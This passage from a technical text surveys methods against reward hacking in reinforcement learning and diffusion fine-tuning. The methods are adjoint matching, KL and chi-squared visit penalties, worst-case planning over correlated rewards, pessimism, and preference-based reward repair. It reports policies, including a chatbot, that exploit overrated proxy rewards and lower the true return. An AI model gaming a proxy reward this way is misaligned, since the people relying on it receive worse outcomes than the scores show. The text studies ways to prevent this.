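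Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is the only critical point of the expected training objective. The maximum principle gives no such guarantee for a single plan. With the terminal reward √(x² + 0.01), standing still at 0 was an extremal. But a policy of standing still everywhere isn't a critical point, because the average costate is positive at any position to the right of 0. The theorem applies to optimization over all possible policies, so training a network with limited capacity could still stop at a worse one.

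The starting noise causes a further difficulty because the policy can't choose it. Suppose half of the starts lead to a good image (score 1) half the time and a plain one (score 0) otherwise, while the other half always lead to a plain one. With λ = 1, the tilted distribution contains 48% good images, but solving the penalised problem separately from each start gives only 37%. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove this bias with a *memoryless* noise schedule, which adds so much noise early on that the finished image is independent of the start. They prove that fine-tuning must use this schedule for users to be free to switch to any other afterwards, including one with no noise.

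In *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore, a learned model of human preferences. Compared with the original generator using its usual guidance, adjoint matching raised PickScore from 21.82 to 23.00. ImageReward, a preference model not used in training, rose from 0.65 to 0.97, but CLIPScore, which measures the match with the prompt, fell from 0.275 to 0.259. These scores are all proxies, so they can't show whether the true return rose.

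Shin and colleagues also make the method up to four times faster by replacing b with a linear function and adjusting the terminal reward to compensate. The costate is then its final value multiplied by a number that depends on time. The optimum is the same, although they don't guarantee convergence to it.

Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, remove the noise and allow penalties f(|u|) on the action u other than the usual u²/2. The best action then points in the direction of the costate p and has size (f')⁻¹(|p|). A costate of 100 produces an action of 100 with the usual penalty but only 4.6 with u⁴/4, so steep errors in the learned reward do less damage. They also cut the time per update on one large model from 345 seconds to 32 by computing costates for only the last few steps. They point out that their deterministic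 version doesn't produce exactly the tilted distribution.

Designers may not want the tilted distribution anyway. Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, consider a generator that produces points in two equally common clusters, both centred on the horizontal axis, with variances of 1 and 4. The reward is −y²/2, where y is the height above the axis. With λ = 1, tilting moves the shares from 50% each to 61% and 39%, however far apart the clusters are. Similarly, a generator of handwritten digits rewarded for brightness may produce more eights instead of brighter digits. Beyler and Bach make the penalty larger early in the process, when the digit's identity is being determined, and smaller later, when the details are filled in. On Gaussian mixtures and handwritten digits, this gave a better trade-off between reward and balance among the clusters or digits.

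None of these methods corrects the learned reward. Adjoint matching can reach the tilted distribution exactly and still produce images the reward overrates, as expected from the theorems on unsafe data for penalised policies.

### Penalising the states a policy visits

A KL penalty on actions can also stay small when behaviour changes a lot. In the earlier office example, a robot that enters the storeroom can never leave. Suppose the reference policy enters it with probability 0.0001 per step and a new policy does so with probability 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the storeroom's share of discounted time rises from 1% to 50%, but the average KL penalty is about 0.02λ.

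*Correlated Proxies* therefore compares how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. Let μ_π and μ_ref be these discounted frequencies, scaled to sum to 1. The *chi-squared divergence* is

χ² = E_π[μ_π/μ_ref] − 1,

which is the earlier coverage coefficient minus 1, with the reference policy's visits as the data. In the storeroom example, √χ² is about 5 when computed on states.

Let c be the correlation between the true and learned rewards over the pairs that the reference policy visits. Measure each reward in units of its standard deviation there, and let a policy's gain be its average reward minus the reference policy's. If the new policy never leaves the pairs that the reference visits, then

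true gain ≥ (1/c)·[learned gain − √((1 − c²)χ²)].

This follows from subtracting c times the standardised true reward from the standardised learned one. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − c² under the reference policy, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − c²)χ²). For example, if the learned gain is 1.5 and χ² = 4, the true gain is at least 0.70 when c = 0.9. When c = 0.5, the lower bound is −0.46, so the new policy may be worse than the reference.

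Based on the bound, we can maximise the learned return minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − c²) times the standard deviation of the learned reward. This penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. With λ = 0.1, the one-in-a-million answer from the earlier example needs a lead of 100 in the learned reward to gain any probability, whereas a lead of 1.4 gave it half the probability under the KL penalty.

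In practice, a classifier trained to tell the two policies' visits apart estimates ln(μ_π/μ_ref). The training algorithm subtracts (λ/√χ²)·(μ_π/μ_ref) from each reward. While the ratio is fixed, a planner could use this adjusted reward in an ordinary Bellman equation, but the ratio changes whenever the policy changes. A costate planner also needs the ratio's gradient with respect to the state. The classifier's training doesn't control that gradient, so it can be as wrong as the slope of the learned reward.

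The paper tests the penalties on simulated traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic policy, and on a chatbot, where a larger reward model replaces the true reward. The table gives the median true reward for each kind of penalty at its best strength.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | Pandemic | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
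| Learned or proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | not tested |

The insulin task shows why the states matter. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives single answers, penalties on actions and on visits are the same, so the last column compares only KL with chi-squared.

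These figures make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because the experimenters chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward. Designers would have to estimate c instead, which requires reliable judgements of the reference policy's behaviour. The bound may also be useless for finding improvements. For every c between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a problem in which some policy improves on the reference under both rewards, but no policy has a positive bound. If the only improvements lie in states that the reference policy never visits, the bound doesn't apply to them. In the pandemic task, the penalised policy closed only about a ninth of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

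### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The chi-squared bound can be improved somewhat, because it doesn't use everything the correlation implies. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compute the exact worst case. Their planner chooses the policy with the highest worst-case true return over all reward functions that have correlation c with the learned one.

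The solution follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Treat functions of state and action as vectors, with lengths and angles defined by averages under the reference policy. The vector μ_π/μ_ref − 1 has length √χ², and its component along the standardised learned reward is the learned gain m. The rest of it therefore has length √(χ² − m²). A standardised true reward has a component c along the learned reward and a perpendicular part of length √(1 − c²). In the worst case, that part points directly against the rest of the policy's vector, so the smallest possible true gain is

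c·m − √(1 − c²)·√(χ² − m²).

With m = 1.5 and χ² = 4, this guarantees a gain of at least 0.77 for c = 0.9, compared with 0.70 from the earlier bound. For c = 0.5, the guaranteed minimum is −0.40 instead of −0.46.

For a fixed policy, the worst reward has an explicit formula in terms of the learned reward and the visit ratio. A planner can use this worst reward as an ordinary reward, improve the policy a little, and then recompute the reward for the new policy. Value-based methods only need to evaluate the worst reward, but computing costates again requires the gradient of the visit ratio.

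In the experiments, the max-min policies had the best worst-case returns and were competitive on the true reward. Part of the improvement came from estimating the ratio better. With the original training schedule, the classifier underestimated how unusual some states were, so the chi-squared method still visited states that the reference policy never reached. Training the classifier longer reduced those visits. In theory, the error in the ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error can take 16 times as much data.

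Liu and colleagues also study true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commuting time. This restriction rules out implausible worst cases and shows which features a policy is most vulnerable to. The advantage shrank when they evaluated the policies on features missing from training, which is a serious weakness if designers worry that they have overlooked something.

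The method also needs a value for c, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This procedure doesn't need the true reward, but it also doesn't test whether the true reward has the chosen correlation. If it doesn't, the true return may be lower than the calculated worst case.

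### Pessimism where data are thin

Another way to describe the plausible rewards is to put a margin b(s, a) around the learned reward R̂(s, a), wide where there is little data and narrow where there is a lot. The lowest reward within the margin is R̃ = R̂ − b, and maximising it is called *pessimism*.

Suppose the margin really does cover the error everywhere. Let J̃ be the return under R̃, π the policy that maximises it, and π\* the truly best policy. Since R̃ never exceeds the true reward,

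J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ J(π\*) − J̃(π) ≤ J(π\*) − J̃(π\*) ≤ 2B,

where B is the total margin along the best policy's behaviour. The earlier bound also included the overestimate along the planner's own behaviour, which could be huge if the planner found a bump. With pessimism that term disappears, so the data need to cover only good behaviour.

In the bump example, subtracting 20 from the terminal reward where data are thin lowers the learned return of the plan that ends at −3 from 2.75 to −17.25. A global planner then goes to 0.8 again, where data are plentiful and the learned reward is exact, so B = 0 and there is no regret.

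Now suppose that the bump is real and there are no data near −3. The same penalty still sends the planner to 0.8, where it earns 0.8 instead of the 2.75 it would earn at −3, a loss of 71% of the available return. No penalty based on the same data could distinguish a real bump from a false one. A doctor who never tries unfamiliar treatments avoids harmful ones but also misses better ones. Pessimism is therefore most attractive when mistakes do much more harm than missed opportunities.

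A planner that follows costates also needs the penalty to have a useful gradient. Subtracting a constant 20 under the bump changes the values there but not the slopes, so gradient ascent in small steps from a plan ending at −4 still climbs the bump and stops at −3, as before. A smooth penalty can instead stop the ascent at a worse point. If the penalty is a bell-shaped hill centred at −3, with height 20 and standard deviation 0.5, the same ascent stops on the far side of the hill at about −3.97, where the true return is about −27.6, worse than at the bump. A planner that compares values globally has neither problem.

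Counting data points becomes impractical when there are many variables, so engineers often train several networks and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Singha combines disagreement among value networks with disagreement among annotators, and gives less weight to the reward where either is high. In tests with simulated annotators, Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents, and near-zero safety violations with up to 30% noise in the annotations.

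Singha also proves that the modified Bellman operator is a contraction, so applying it repeatedly converges to a unique fixed point. This does not guarantee a high true return. Any such guarantee depends on Singha's assumption that the average size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. If every judge in the running example believed that the target was at 2, the networks and the annotators would agree, and the planner would still go to 1.6. Reducing the weight of an uncertain reward can also make an action look better than before, since a filter that multiplies a reward of −10 by one half raises it to −5.

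### Repairing the reward with new comparisons

Penalties add no evidence about the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead use the planner's behaviour to find where the reward is wrong. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction g to a reward written by a designer. In each round, it optimises a policy for the current reward, and a judge compares that policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy. PBRR then refits g to all the comparisons so far.

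A comparison alone doesn't determine what to correct. If the reward ranks a pair wrongly, g could raise the score of the better trajectory or lower the score of the worse one. PBRR prefers to lower the worse one, because reward hacking usually exploits scores that are too high. Its training loss is

preference loss + λ₁·(average g² on pairs the original reward ranks correctly) + λ₂·(average g² on the preferred trajectory of the other pairs),

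where g is summed along each trajectory. The two weights shrink over time, so later data can overrule this preference.

In the bump example, the planner would first propose going to −3. A judge who compared this with standing still would almost certainly prefer standing still, and the correction would lower the reward near −3. If the correction stayed local, the next plan would go to 0.8. A learned reward with 50 separate bumps might need 50 such rounds, and someone has to carry out or simulate each bad plan before the judge can reject it.

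Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for a version that explores more widely when the comparisons leave several policies plausible. If the true return is a weighted sum of known features and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, the total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound on average regret per round roughly halves when T quadruples. This matches an earlier method's bound up to a constant factor, so it doesn't show that starting from a written reward saves comparisons.

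The experiments use a simpler version that the regret bound doesn't cover. A separate theorem shows that once this version's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But the theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and compares every relevant pair of trajectories, while the simulated judges in the experiments were noisy.

The experimental results are still encouraging. On the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks and a small grid world, PBRR matched or outperformed every alternative within the number of comparisons allowed. After two corrections it was clearly ahead on all but the traffic task, where it matched the best alternative. It also worked with a randomly initialised reference policy. Such a policy would be useless as an anchor for a KL penalty, but PBRR only needs the reference to provide an informative contrast.

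A value-based planner can use the repaired reward directly, because the correction is a sum over steps. A costate planner can differentiate the repaired reward, but the repair may leave a ripple in it. The planners in the experiments used policy gradients, which avoided that problem. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimised the repaired insulin reward for longer than they had during the repair, the true return eventually fell. Further comparisons might correct that too, but each would require a human judge to assess two trajectories of 5,760 steps.
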